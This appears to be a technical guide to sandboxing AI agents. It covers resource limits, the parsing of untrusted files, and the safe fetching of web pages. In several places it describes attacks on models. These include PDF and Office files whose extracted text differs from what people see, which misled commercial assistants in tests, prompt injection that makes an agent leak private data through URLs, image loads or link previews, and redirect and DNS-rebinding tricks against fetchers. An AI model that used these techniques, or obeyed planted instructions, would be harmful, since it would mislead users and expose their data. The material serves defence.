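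On a rented server, runaway work also costs money. Podala Narasimha says agents can exhaust a budget by, for example, repeating the same repair in a loop or starting too many parallel tasks. Besides capping costs, he recommends limiting how often an agent may act and adding circuit breakers, which stop it after repeated failures. OpenAI warns developers who use its hosted agent sandboxes that closing the stream of progress messages does not cancel the task.

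Sandboxes can account for much of an agent's cost. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran three OpenAI models on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Processor and memory charges made up 16.4% of the total cost for GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% for GPT-6 Luna. Model prices have fallen quickly while server prices have barely changed, so this share is likely to grow.

### Control groups, quotas and timers

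On Linux, operators set most resource limits with control groups, or cgroups. A cgroup is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and limits. Any process that a member starts joins the same group, so a script can't get a new allowance by launching a copy of itself. Operators can put one group inside another, for example to give each tool call its own limit within a larger limit for the session.

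Cgroups can cap the number of processes and the speed of disk access, but not the amount of disk space. To limit disk space, an operator can set a disk quota, which limits how much a user or folder may store, or give the sandbox a virtual disk of fixed size. Some systems keep temporary files in memory, where they count towards the memory limit.

A limit on running time can apply to wall-clock time, which is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, or to CPU time, which counts only the periods when a processor is working on the program. A script that waits forever for a reply uses almost no CPU time, so only a wall-clock limit will stop it. A program that keeps four cores busy for 10 seconds uses 40 seconds of CPU time, so a CPU-time limit is useful for controlling cost. It is also fairer on a busy machine, where a program may spend much of its wall-clock time waiting for a processor.

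The table shows what happens when a program reaches each limit on Linux.

| Limit | Set with | What happens |
| :- | :- | :- |
| CPU | `cpu.max` | The program slows down |
| Memory, soft limit | `memory.high` | The kernel tries to free memory and slows the program |
| Memory, hard limit | `memory.max` | If the kernel can't free enough memory, it kills a process in the group |
| Number of processes | `pids.max` | The program can't start more processes or threads |
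| Disk space | Disk quota | Writing to the disk fails |
| Wall-clock time | Timer outside the sandbox | The harness kills the command |

The kernel can slow a program that exceeds its CPU limit because new processor time becomes available every period. A limit of half a core, for example, might let the program run for 50 milliseconds in every 100, then make it wait for the next period. Memory stays in use until it is freed, so if a program needs more than its hard limit and the kernel can find nothing to free, the program cannot continue.

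Published examples combine several of these limits. Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox gets one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. Boxer, a small open-source sandbox based on gVisor, also caps processes, open files and wall-clock time, according to its *Resource Limits* documentation. Each request can override the server's default limits. Operators who use such a feature should make sure the model can't choose the new values, or at least that a higher fixed limit still applies.

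### Killing every process

When time runs out, the harness has to stop every process the command started. Suppose the harness starts a shell, the shell starts Python, and Python starts four worker processes to read parts of the spreadsheet. If the harness kills only the shell, Python and its workers may keep using memory and processor time after the harness has recorded the command as finished.

Killing processes one at a time, from parent to child, is unreliable. A process can start another while the harness is still working through the list, and a process whose parent has exited no longer appears under that parent. Cgroups avoid both problems because a process stays in its group after its parent exits. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) explains that the kernel's `cgroup.kill` command ends every process in a group, including any that start during the operation. The `memory.oom.group`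 setting does the same when the group runs out of memory. Without it, the kernel might kill one worker and leave the others waiting indefinitely for its result.

Killing the whole group is a problem if it also contains the harness. In the set-up Zheng and colleagues studied, Claude Code ran in the same container as its commands, so running out of memory could destroy the agent's conversation along with the faulty script. Their system gives each shell command its own temporary cgroup, so the kernel can stop the command and leave the agent running.

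The system is also designed to avoid killing sessions. When an important session is short of memory, the system first slows the less important ones and can then freeze them. A small test replayed memory records from three agent sessions that together needed 1,233 MB on a machine limited to 1,100 MB. All three sessions finished with the system running, whereas the kernel killed one without it. The test ran the records at 50 times normal speed and involved no live agents.

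### What to tell the model

When the kernel kills a process for using too much memory, it often leaves no explanation. The model may then run the same script again, or look for a bug in correct code. The harness should report which limit the script hit, what the limit was and how much the script had used.

Zheng and colleagues' system adds such a message to the command's error output, with the peak memory and a suggestion to run a smaller job. For the spreadsheet, the model could then load only the region and amount columns. The design is sensible, but Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested how well agents respond to these messages.

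Telling the model about a time limit beforehand can prevent timeouts. The description of the newest version of Anthropic's code tool includes a 90-second limit on each Python cell, a block of code that runs within a continuing Python session, so Claude can split long work into several cells. If a cell takes too long, Claude receives a normal result with a failure code and a timeout message, according to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*. A shell tool from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, likewise returns what each command printed and whether it exited or timed out. Partial output can show how far a script got before the timeout.

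A CPU limit causes no error, so the model may not know it has taken effect. This usually does little harm, but it can mislead an agent trying to make a program faster. Li and colleagues repeated 10 tool calls 10 times each with different amounts of CPU and memory. With fewer resources, the calls took longer and their times varied more. An agent comparing two versions of a program could therefore choose the slower one because the faster one ran while the server was busy.

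Providers create this risk when they promise sandboxes more resources in total than the server has, expecting they won't all be busy at once. Li and colleagues' system delays the model's reply until the server has enough capacity for the tool call. The delay looks to the agent like a slow model, and the measurement stays accurate. The system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserved full resources for every sandbox.

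### Documented limits of hosted code tools

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run model-written code on their own servers. The table lists the limits in their documentation, with a dash where a tool's documentation gives no figure.

| Tool | CPU and memory | Disk | Running time | Expiry |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic code execution | 1 CPU, 5 GiB | 5 GiB | 90 seconds per Python cell | 30 days after creation |
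| OpenAI Code Interpreter | 1 GB by default; 4, 16 or 64 GB on request | – | – | After 20 minutes without use |
| OpenAI-hosted agent sandbox | 2 CPUs and 4 GB by default; also 1 CPU and 1 GB, or 4 CPUs and 16 GB | – | – | Possible after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals |
| Google Gemini code execution | – | – | 30 seconds | – |

Anthropic's 90-second limit applies only when Claude's Python code can call other tools. Every call also has a maximum running time, but Anthropic gives no figure for it. Anthropic saves an idle container to storage after about five minutes, and a later request can restore it.

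According to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container keeps the same memory limit for its whole life, and higher limits cost more. A developer who sets the limit too low has to create a new container and upload the files again. OpenAI lets developers set the idle expiry for its hosted shell tool.

Google's figure comes from *การเรียกใช้โค้ด*, the Thai edition of its code execution page. If the code fails, Gemini can rewrite it up to five times. The Thai edition's examples use an older model than those in the English edition, *Code execution*, so the limits may have changed. Google also offers larger environments for agents. The developer Vincent Schmalbach reports that these have four processor cores and 16 GB of memory, stop after 15 idle minutes and disappear after seven days without activity.

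Developers shouldn't assume that code may run indefinitely if no time limit is stated. They can set a timeout in the application, but when it expires, the application has to cancel the remote work as well as stop waiting for the answer.

### How much coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues recorded memory and processor use every second while Claude Code worked on 144 software tasks. They ran 33 of the tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and set no resource limits.

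Memory use was low most of the time, with high peaks that mostly lasted only a second or two. Claude Code itself needed about 185 MB. Tests and software installation typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. In the most extreme task, which involved medical images, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average of 264 MB. Other tasks peaked as low as 197 MB.

Average processor use was only 13.2% of a core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so memory limited how many agents could share the machine. Reserving 4 GB for each agent would allow only 32 on a server with 128 GB, and most of that memory would be unused nearly all the time. Setting the limit near average memory use would kill ordinary test runs.

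Resource use depended much more on what the agent ran than on which tool it called. A typical git command added 13.5 MB of memory, while the heaviest 5% of test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. Resource use was also hard to predict from earlier runs. One task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds in three attempts because the model solved it differently each time.

Li and colleagues also found short bursts of processor use, but in the two tasks they plotted, memory stayed in use between tool calls. Programs that keep running or keep data loaded between calls could explain the difference. An operator whose agents work this way can't assume that memory will be free while the model is generating text.

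Repeated attempts can increase the demand for resources. Zheng and colleagues found at least three consecutive runs of the same test command in 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks. Much of this may be normal editing and testing, but one agent made 56 attempts in a row. In the worst case, repeated runs left 502 MB of memory unreleased, so a limit high enough for the first attempt could be too low for a later one.

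These measurements come from one harness and one set of coding tasks, with models that are no longer the strongest available. They are stronger evidence that peaks far exceed averages than of what limit would suit another kind of work.

### Choosing limits for the spreadsheet script

Suppose a company wants to run the spreadsheet task on a server, and its largest order files have about 300,000 rows. The model writes a new script each time, so the operator should test several scripts. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

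1. The operator runs three scripts on the largest file, without tight limits. The kernel's own record of peak memory, `memory.peak`, shows 520, 580 and 640 MB. This is more reliable than checking once a second, which can miss a short peak.
2. Doubling the highest peak gives 1,280 MB. The operator sets the hard limit at 1,300 MB and the soft limit at 1,000 MB.
3. The slowest script takes 10 seconds. The operator allows three times as long, which gives a wall-clock limit of 30 seconds.
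4. The operator allows one processor core, 64 processes and threads, and 200 MB of disk space, which is plenty for the file and a short table of totals.
5. The operator runs a script with an endless loop and another that keeps claiming memory, and checks that both stop and leave no processes behind.

The margins are judgements. A larger margin stops fewer legitimate scripts, but it lets a faulty script waste more resources and leaves room for fewer scripts on the server. With 32 GB available for scripts, about 25 scripts could reach this memory limit at once. A small spreadsheet file can still be a large job, because these files are compressed and expand when a program opens them.

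With these figures, the script would fit in Anthropic's container. It would also fit in OpenAI's default 1 GB container, but with less spare memory than the operator wanted, so the 4 GB size would be safer. Google's 30-second limit matches the operator's own.

A time limit on each call doesn't limit the total running time of a task. If the model ran a script 56 times and it hit a 30-second limit each time, the runs would take 28 minutes, and the operator would also pay for the model's replies. The operator could stop the task after three timeouts or five minutes of total running time, and report the failure to the user.

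### How long a sandbox should last

The simplest policy is to create a sandbox for each task and destroy it afterwards. Piao and colleagues' service gives each session its own virtual machine and deletes it, with all its files, when the session ends. This also stops any leftover processes and prevents altered programs or conflicting software versions from carrying over to the next task.

NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes collect downloaded packages, generated scripts, saved credentials and confidential code from earlier projects. An attacker who takes over an agent during a harmless task may find material from a sensitive one. NVIDIA recommends destroying and rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as weekly for a virtual machine, when creating a new one for every task is impractical.

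In Zheng and colleagues' tests, preparing a new container and starting the agent took 31–48% of the total task time, excluding downloads. Most of the delay came from their container software adjusting file ownership in disk images, which had a median size of 3.5 GB. Smaller images, a different set-up or a pool of sandboxes prepared in advance could avoid much of this delay, so the figure doesn't apply to disposable sandboxes in general.

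Destroying a sandbox also destroys unfinished work. When an OpenAI Code Interpreter container expires, its files cannot be recovered, so OpenAI advises developers to save anything they need on their own systems. OpenAI's hosted agent sandboxes publish copies of files from an output folder after each turn, and the copies stay available after the sandbox is gone.

Some services let developers choose between a new sandbox and an existing one. Anthropic's code tool uses a new container for each request unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes the same choice, with an existing sandbox keeping its files and packages.

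An idle timeout doesn't limit a container's total lifetime, because each use resets it. A Code Interpreter container that receives a request every 15 minutes won't reach its 20-minute expiry, and could accumulate data for as long as the requests continue. Anthropic's 30-day limit runs from the container's creation, so activity can't extend it. But a 10-second calculation doesn't require keeping a customer's orders for 30 days.

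For the spreadsheet task, the operator should save the totals, then immediately delete the sandbox. A coding agent may reasonably keep its sandbox for several days to avoid reinstalling a large project. The developer can make the sandbox easy to rebuild by keeping the code in version control, the installation steps in a script, and credentials with a broker outside the sandbox.

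## Processing uploaded and downloaded files

The parser that turns a document into text or images for the model needs a sandbox even if the model never runs a script, because a stranger may have chosen the document's contents. The sandbox protects the computer and its other files from a hostile document, but it cannot ensure that the model receives the same text that a person sees when opening the document.

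### From upload to context

Suppose the user uploads the spreadsheet of orders to a chat assistant. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, explains that a modern Office file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, most of them in XML, a format that labels data with tags. The spreadsheet typically reaches the model in five steps:

1. The harness identifies the file's type and picks a parser.
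2. The parser unpacks the archive.
3. The parser reads the files inside, which store the cells, their formatting and the names of the sheets.
4. An extractor, often part of the same library, chooses which contents to include, how to write each value and what order to put them in.
5. The harness adds the resulting text to the context.

Files that an agent downloads go through the same steps, often before any person has looked at them.

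The type check decides which parser receives the file, so a mistake can send a hostile file to a parser that the operator never meant to expose. An extension such as `.xlsx` doesn't prove a file's type. A carefully made file can also fool software that examines the contents, according to the *Security Model* of Apache Tika, an open-source toolkit that extracts text from many file types. Operators can reduce the risk by disabling parsers for file types the task doesn't need.

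Checking a file's type by its contents means opening the file, so the check needs limits too. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46105* (2026) describes a flaw in Docling, an open-source tool that prepares documents for AI applications. Docling's type check lacked security controls, so a malicious archive could exhaust memory or disk space during the check.

Where the parser runs depends on the product. Coding agents usually write scripts that call parsing libraries, so the parser runs under the same limits as the agent's commands. Chat assistants convert uploads with their own undocumented software. If the parser runs on a company's server, a malicious file could expose other data there even when the model can't run code.

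### Why the parser needs its own sandbox

File formats are complicated, so their parsers are likely to contain mistakes. The standard for Office files alone is more than 5,000 pages long. Apache Tika's *Security* lists dozens of past flaws in Tika and the libraries it uses, including endless loops, exhausted memory, access to files on the server and archive unpacking that could write files outside the intended folder.

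Tika's developers test new releases on about two million files from the web. They still tell users to assume that a hostile file may crash, hang or take over the parser, and to run the parser in a sandbox with network isolation, resource limits and few permissions.

Apache Tika's *Release 4.0.0* (2026) moved parsing into a separate process wherever possible. If a file makes that process run out of memory, the process stops and Tika starts another, while the main server keeps running. A program that calls Tika's parser directly doesn't get this protection.

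A separate process is only part of a sandbox. Tika limits the process's memory and running time, but not which files the parser may read or which addresses it may contact. Operators have to restrict file and network access themselves. For example, an operator could parse the spreadsheet in a disposable container or virtual machine with a read-only copy of the upload, an empty folder for the extracted text, and no network access or credentials.

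### Flaws in Tika and Docling

Two recent flaws involved XML external entities, which are references in an XML file to content stored elsewhere. A parser that follows them may open other files on the server or send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach. A parser for untrusted files should normally ignore external entities.

In August 2025, Apache disclosed a flaw of this kind in how Tika handled forms inside PDF files, and named Tika's PDF module as the affected component. In December, Allison (2025) explained in *CVE-2025-66516* that a hostile file entered through the PDF module, but the faulty code and its fix were in Tika's core. Anyone who had updated the PDF module without updating the core to version 3.2.2 or later was still vulnerable. The August notice also did not mention that Tika's 1.x releases keep the PDF parser in a different package, so teams using those releases could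 have missed that the notice applied to them.

SecurityWeek's *Critical Apache Tika Vulnerability Leads to XXE Injection* reports a severity of 10 out of 10 for the new notice, up from 8.4 for the original. It also reports that other software packages include the affected modules. Operators therefore need to check the version of every Tika component on their systems, including those bundled with other products.

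Docling's flaw, CVE-2026-44020, was in its parser for files from the US Patent and Trademark Office. According to OSV's *GHSA-m88r-rg27-5xfg* (2026), an attacker could use a malicious file to read files on the server, send requests from the server or exhaust its memory. NVD's *CVE-2026-44020 Detail* lists the affected versions as 2.13.0 up to, but not including, 2.74.0. The fixed version blocks external references but still accepts the declarations that genuine patent files need.

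Docling's notice has a severity score of 7.5, which reflects only the risk of an outage. The text also lists file access, so a team that schedules updates by score could underrate the problem. For users who can't update, the notice recommends avoiding untrusted patent files and limiting memory and processor time. Those limits would keep a file from exhausting the server but wouldn't prevent it from reading other files.

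The same three limits would have contained both flaws:

| What a hostile file could do | Limit that contains it |
| :- | :- |
| Read other files on the server | The parser can open only the uploaded file and its own program files |
| Send requests to internal systems | The parser has no network access |
| Exhaust the server's memory | The sandbox has a memory cap and a time limit |

Even with the network blocked, the parser could expose other files, because text from any file it opens could end up in the model's context. The parser's own program files should therefore contain no secrets.

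### Decompression bombs

Compression saves space by storing repetitive data in a shorter form. A decompression bomb is a small file that expands enough to fill the memory or disk of the computer that opens it. The expansion ratio is the expanded size divided by the compressed size.

Most ZIP software can reach a compression ratio of at most 1,032 to 1 in one round, according to Vice's *the most clever zip bomb ever made explodes a 46mb file*. A service that accepts uploads of up to 10 MB could therefore need to store about 10 GB for each one. Nesting archives can multiply the ratio, so two layers at 1,000 to 1 could give a million to 1. A well-known example, 42.zip, takes up about 42 KB and unpacks in several layers to 4.5 petabytes, a ratio of roughly 107 billion to 1.

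Refusing nested archives doesn't stop all zip bombs. *A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes a 10 MB archive that expands to 281 TB in a single round of decompression, a ratio of about 28 million to 1.

Other file types can contain compressed data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59200* (2026) describes a flaw in Pillow, a Python library for images, that let a PDF of about 950 KB expand to 1 GB in memory. Pillow used the length stated in the file as an initial estimate and set no upper limit on the decompressed size. In December 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, listed 401 known vulnerabilities involving highly compressed data.

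A parser has to count data as it unpacks a file and stop at a fixed limit, because the sizes stated in a hostile file may be false. Docling added such limits after the flaw in its type check, which also affected its parser for an archive format used for scanned books. Apache Tika's *Setting Limits* gives that toolkit's defaults. A dash in the table means the source gives no figure.

| Cap | Docling's fix | Tika's default |
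| :- | :- | :- |
| Total unpacked size | 300 MB | 10 GiB when saving embedded files |
| Size of each file | 10 MB | – |
| Number of files | 1,000 | Unlimited |
| Archives within archives | – | 10 levels |
| Expansion ratio | – | 100 to 1 |
| Running time | – | 1 hour |

The caps work together. In Docling, 1,000 files of 10 MB each would take up 10 GB, but the 300 MB limit on total size prevents most of that expansion. Tika limits the ratio of characters extracted to bytes read, but checks it only after a million characters because a tiny file can have a high ratio and still be harmless. A 10 MB file could still produce a billion characters without exceeding the 100 to 1 limit. Tika also offers a cap on total characters, which is off by default.

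Suppose a genuine file of 300,000 orders is 15 MB and expands to 120 MB, a ratio of 8 to 1. An operator could cap the expansion ratio at 50 to 1 and the expanded size at 200 MB. These caps leave room for larger files, but expansion would stop at about 48 MB for a hostile 950 KB file and at 200 MB for a hostile 10 MB file.

Apache Tika's *Security* warns that Tika's output limits don't limit the work a parser does to produce that output. The sandbox therefore needs its own memory quota and timer. It also needs a disk limit, because Tika cannot control how many temporary files its libraries write. A one-hour timeout is far too long for a spreadsheet that normally takes seconds. Tika's server defaulted to five minutes before version 4.0.0.

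When a parser reaches a cap, the harness should tell the model that the text is incomplete. This can be hard with Tika, which still reports success if it reaches the 10 GiB cap while saving embedded files, and records the missing files only as a log warning.

### Converting files to safer formats

Content disarm and reconstruction rebuilds a document from the parts that conform to its format and removes embedded objects. This can remove malware before the file reaches another parser or a person, but it can also remove something the user needs, such as a spreadsheet embedded in a report. The reconstruction tool has to parse the original file, so it needs a sandbox too.

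Extracting plain text does not sanitize a file. Tika's output can contain links, spreadsheet formulas and control characters from the original. Its developers advise users to treat the output as untrusted and sanitize it before displaying it in a browser or loading it into a spreadsheet.

Another option is to render each page as an image and have the model read it. This discards scripts, embedded files and any text that doesn't appear on the page. It also discards the structure of cells, tables and sheets, which software uses to search a document and calculate with its contents.

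Li estimates that rendering a document and reading it with a vision model costs roughly 100 times as much as extracting its text. The gap grows with the number of pages. At 50 rows a page, 300,000 orders would fill 6,000 pages, so images suit a short contract much better than the order file. Images also don't prevent prompt injection, because the model can still read instructions visible on the page.

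### When extracted text differs from what people see

When a person opens a document, they see what Excel or a PDF viewer displays, while a model usually receives text from an extractor. If the two programs follow different rules, the person and the model can get different information from the same file. Isolating the extractor doesn't prevent this, because the extractor reads only the file it is supposed to read.

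Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet in which the total is stored as 1,000,000 but formatted to display in thousands, so a person sees $1,000 in Excel. Many extractors ignore the format and give the model 1,000,000. A manager could approve a budget of $1,000, and an agent could then act on $1,000,000.

Excel users often display figures in thousands, so files made without any intent to deceive can also mislead a model. If a column heading says "thousands of dollars" and the extractor returns the stored value, 1,000,000, instead of the displayed 1,000, the model could report a billion dollars. Li found that 7% of a sample of 917 real spreadsheets had number formats that materially changed a displayed value.

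Prompt injection detectors don't detect this problem, because the file contains no instructions to the model. The risk is greatest when one person checks the document and another person or an agent acts on the model's answer.

### PDF documents

A PDF file stores the instructions for drawing a page separately from much of the information that software uses to recover its text. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) confirmed 25 ways the two can disagree. Some involved text that people can't see. In others, the whole page was visible, but extractors returned different words or put them in a different order.

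Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF parsers and found mismatches in all of them. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest, at 9 of 25, and the open-source library PDFium had the most, at 22.

Liu and Ming then tested whether the mismatches changed models' answers on seven commercial platforms. On each platform, between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches did. This count includes any mismatch that worked at least once in ten attempts, but nearly all of those worked in eight or more. As a control, they removed the mismatches and ran the tests another 1,260 times, and no model gave the false answer.

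Whether a mismatch worked depended more on the software that prepared the file than on the model. The same 15 mismatches worked against three Anthropic models of different capability. With GPT-5.4, 21 worked through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Microsoft's cloud.

Results for Google's Gemini 3 show both the value of rendering pages as images and a weakness in relying on it. Through the API, 12 mismatches worked. In the web chat, none worked in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that Gemini was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 worked. Liu and Ming infer that Gemini had switched to text extraction, probably to save money, and users received no notice. An operator who relies on rendering should split or refuse long documents instead of silently switching methods.

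Filters for hidden text gave only partial protection. One extractor's built-in filter removed some kinds of hidden text but missed others, and such filters can't correct a mismatch in fully visible text.

Liu and Ming also built a scanner that flags the structures behind the mismatches. It took less than 0.3 seconds per academic PDF, while rendering the pages and recognising their text took more than 20 seconds. But it gave high-confidence warnings about fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and all 30 warnings they inspected were harmless. The scanner is therefore more useful for choosing files to examine than for blocking them. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper.

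### Office documents

In a November 2026 study, Li examined ten extractors for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 31 channels, or places in a file that can hold text, where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person would see. In 19, an extractor included content that the normal view hides, such as speaker notes or hidden rows. In the other 12, an extractor left out visible content, such as page footers.

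These features are common in harmless documents. In Li's sample of real files, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 56% of Word documents had footers. A filter that rejected every file with such features would block too many harmless files to be useful. Of the seven spreadsheet extractors, only Tika returned the $1,000 displayed by the number format in the budget example.

In October 2026, Li ran five tests, ten times each, on eight products:

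- the chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot
- the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Google's Antigravity

A run counted as misleading if the product accepted the false version without mentioning a discrepancy. Each product was misled in all ten runs of at least one test, and 64% of the 400 runs were misleading. The number format was the most effective, misleading seven of the eight products in at least nine of ten runs.

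Results differed widely between products from the same company. The tests misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of runs and Claude Code in 24%. They misled Gemini in 100% of runs and Antigravity in 22%. Claude Code and Antigravity often unpacked a file and inspected its parts. Codex and Copilot CLI relied more on standard extraction, and the tests misled each of them in more than 80% of runs.

A more capable model doesn't solve the problem if it receives only the wrong text. Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the text that one extractor produced for four of the tests. All three models gave the false answer every time, but they were right every time when given text from a matching clean document. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had ignored the number format in those cells too.

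Li used few documents for each test, so the percentages are a rough guide to how often these products would fail in normal use. The controlled comparison is stronger evidence about the cause because only the extracted text changed.

### Prism

Li's proposed defence, Prism, reconstructs the text a person would see and gives it to the model. The Office standard determines much of what that person would see, including which rows are hidden and how numbers are displayed. Prism applies those rules directly to the file in about half a millisecond, while markitdown, a widely used extractor, takes 63 milliseconds.

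The standard doesn't fully determine the layout of a page or slide. For these cases, Prism renders the document in two programs and has a vision model read both images. If the results agree, Prism uses them. Otherwise, it flags the passage as ambiguous. This takes about 12 seconds per document. Nearly every presentation needs it, compared with about 21% of Word documents and 4% of spreadsheets.

Prism corrected all five tests. Li also made 28 new documents to test the fast method and gave the extracted text to the same three models. The models gave false answers in all 84 cases with ordinary extraction and in none with Prism's text.

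Prism can also run alongside an existing extractor and report differences, which suits coding agents because they choose their own tools. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents. The fast method doesn't yet cover text in Excel charts or the contents of PowerPoint files. Li has also not fully tested Prism against attacks that use text whose visibility depends on how a program draws the page.

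Giving the model only the displayed text can cause calculation errors. If Excel shows an order of $1,234,567 as $1,235 in thousands, the displayed figure is $433 too high, and such errors can add up across many orders. For the spreadsheet task, the harness could give the model both values wherever they differ. Antigravity did something similar in one of Li's tests. It reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000, which lets the user decide which figure to use.

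## Fetching web pages and running a browser

A web page, like an uploaded file, may come from a stranger, so the software that reads it also needs a sandbox. Fetching a page adds risks that parsing a file offline doesn't, because the request can carry private data out or reach a system that is closed to outsiders. A full browser may also be logged in to the user's accounts.

### Search, fetchers and full browsers

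| Tool | Where its requests go | What it can expose |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Search or cached copy | The search provider | The search terms |
| Page fetcher | The live site | The address it requests, and any internal page it can reach |
| Full browser | The live site, and other servers that supply parts of the page | The same, plus any account it is logged in to |

A search tool returns results, or stored copies of pages, from a provider's index. When the agent reads a stored copy, it sends no request to the site, but the search terms can still leak data. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits tested several browsers with built-in agents and extracted private data through Google searches. This worked because site owners can monitor some of the searches that lead to their pages. Personalized results can also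 bring private details, such as the user's location, into the context.

A page fetcher requests a page and turns it into text. The one described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* reads text and PDFs, but it can't read pages that rely on JavaScript to display their contents. It sometimes returns a cached copy, so the text may be slightly out of date.

A full browser runs the page's scripts, so an agent can use nearly any site, fill in forms and click buttons. But these scripts are untrusted and can exploit flaws in the browser. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes.

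For the spreadsheet task, the agent can check one population figure with a search result or a fetcher. It would need a browser only if the statistics office's site used scripts to display the figure, and even then it wouldn't need to log in.

### Requests to internal addresses

A fetcher on a company's server can often reach systems that outsiders can't, such as an internal website or the address from which a cloud server gets its credentials. In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets the server to make a request they couldn't make directly. With an agent, the outsider may only need to put the address in something the model reads.

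INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) describes a fetching tool that checked only that an address began with `http` or `https` and had a valid format, not where it led. The tool returned the fetched page in its output, so an internal page or a cloud server's credentials could have ended up in the model's context.

A fetcher that blocks internal addresses can still miss some, because the same numerical address can be written in several ways. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) describes this flaw in auth-fetch-mcp, a tool server that fetches pages behind a login. Its developers wrote their own check for internal addresses, which failed to recognise one of the alternative forms. A check is more reliable if it first converts every address to one standard form, preferably with a well-tested library.

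### Redirects and second lookups

A redirect is a server reply that gives the client another address to load instead. Most web software follows redirects automatically, so a fetcher that checks only the first address may load an address that its check would have blocked.

Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55523* describes this flaw in PraisonAI, a system for running teams of agents. PraisonAI's fetcher blocked direct requests to internal addresses but did not check redirects, so a public address could pass the check and then redirect to an internal one. Corgea's *DeepSeek TUI has SSRF via HTTP Redirect Bypass in fetch_url Tool* describes the same mistake in another agent's fetcher, which checked the first address but then followed up to five redirects without checking them.

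PraisonAI's maintainers turned off automatic redirects and made the fetcher check each new address before following it, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55523*. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524* describes a second gap, which allowed DNS rebinding. The fetcher looked up the hostname once to check it, but the software making the connection then looked it up again and could get an internal address.

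A fetcher can close these gaps by handling each request in four steps:

1. It accepts only `http` and `https` addresses.
2. It looks up the hostname and refuses the request if any result is a local, private or other reserved address.
3. It connects to one of the numerical addresses it has just checked, without a second lookup.
4. If the reply is a redirect, it treats the new address as a new request and returns to step 1, up to a fixed number of times.

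SecureLayer7 lists four flaws of this general kind in PraisonAI's package, so a team shouldn't assume that fixing one fixes the others. It is safer to also run the fetcher in a network with no route to internal systems, because a mistake in the four steps would then expose much less.

### How a web address carries data out

A web server usually logs the full URL of each request, including any data in it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can get a model to request a URL that contains private data, such as an email address or a document's title. The attacker then reads the data in the server's logs.

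This can happen even if the model has no web tool. If its answer includes an image, the chat application may load the image from the address the model wrote, without the user clicking anything.

Johann Rehberger reported this problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. That May, Microsoft changed Bing Chat so that it generally did not load such images. OpenAI added its first protection in December but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps at first. Researchers have since found dozens of similar flaws in other AI products.

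Link previews create the same risk in messaging apps. When someone posts a link, the app may fetch the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts a link that contains private data, the preview sends that data to the site before anyone clicks. The security company PromptArmor found in 2026 that the agent OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Developers can turn off previews for an agent's Slack messages, as Willison (2024) noted, citing Rehberger.

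Other software makes these requests, so a fetcher's rules don't apply to them. Developers therefore have to check every place where an application displays the model's output, as well as the tools the model calls.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetch rules

One way to prevent these leaks is to let an agent open only well-known sites. OpenAI considers this insufficient because many of these sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. A strict list also causes frequent warnings, which people may learn to click through.

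OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. It runs a crawler that collects web pages for an index without access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT can automatically load any address the crawler has recorded. An address that the model has composed from a user's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If an address isn't there, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening it.

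OpenAI calls this protection Safe Url. According to *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026), it also covers pages and bookmarks opened in Atlas, the company's agentic browser, and searches by its Deep Research agent. When OpenAI asks the user to approve a request, it shows the information that would leave the conversation.

Anthropic's rule depends on where the model got the address. As of June 2026, its fetch tool for developers accepted addresses from four sources:

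- the user's messages
- web search results
- pages it had already fetched
- the output of tools that run in the developer's own application

It refused addresses that Claude had composed itself, addresses from Anthropic's hosted code tools, and any address longer than 250 characters.

Since the July 2026 leak that Willison described, Claude's chat product can no longer follow links inside fetched pages. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally.

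The two rules restrict different kinds of work. OpenAI's rule lets an agent follow links from page to page if the crawler has recorded each one, which suits open-ended research. But it could block a genuine page that few people visit, such as a table the statistics office generates for a single query. Under Anthropic's newer rule, the chat product can open an obscure page if the user supplies its address, but Claude may have to search for the next page instead of following a link to it. Rehberger believes ChatGPT also accepts any address the user types, so the user in the spreadsheet task could paste the right address into either product.

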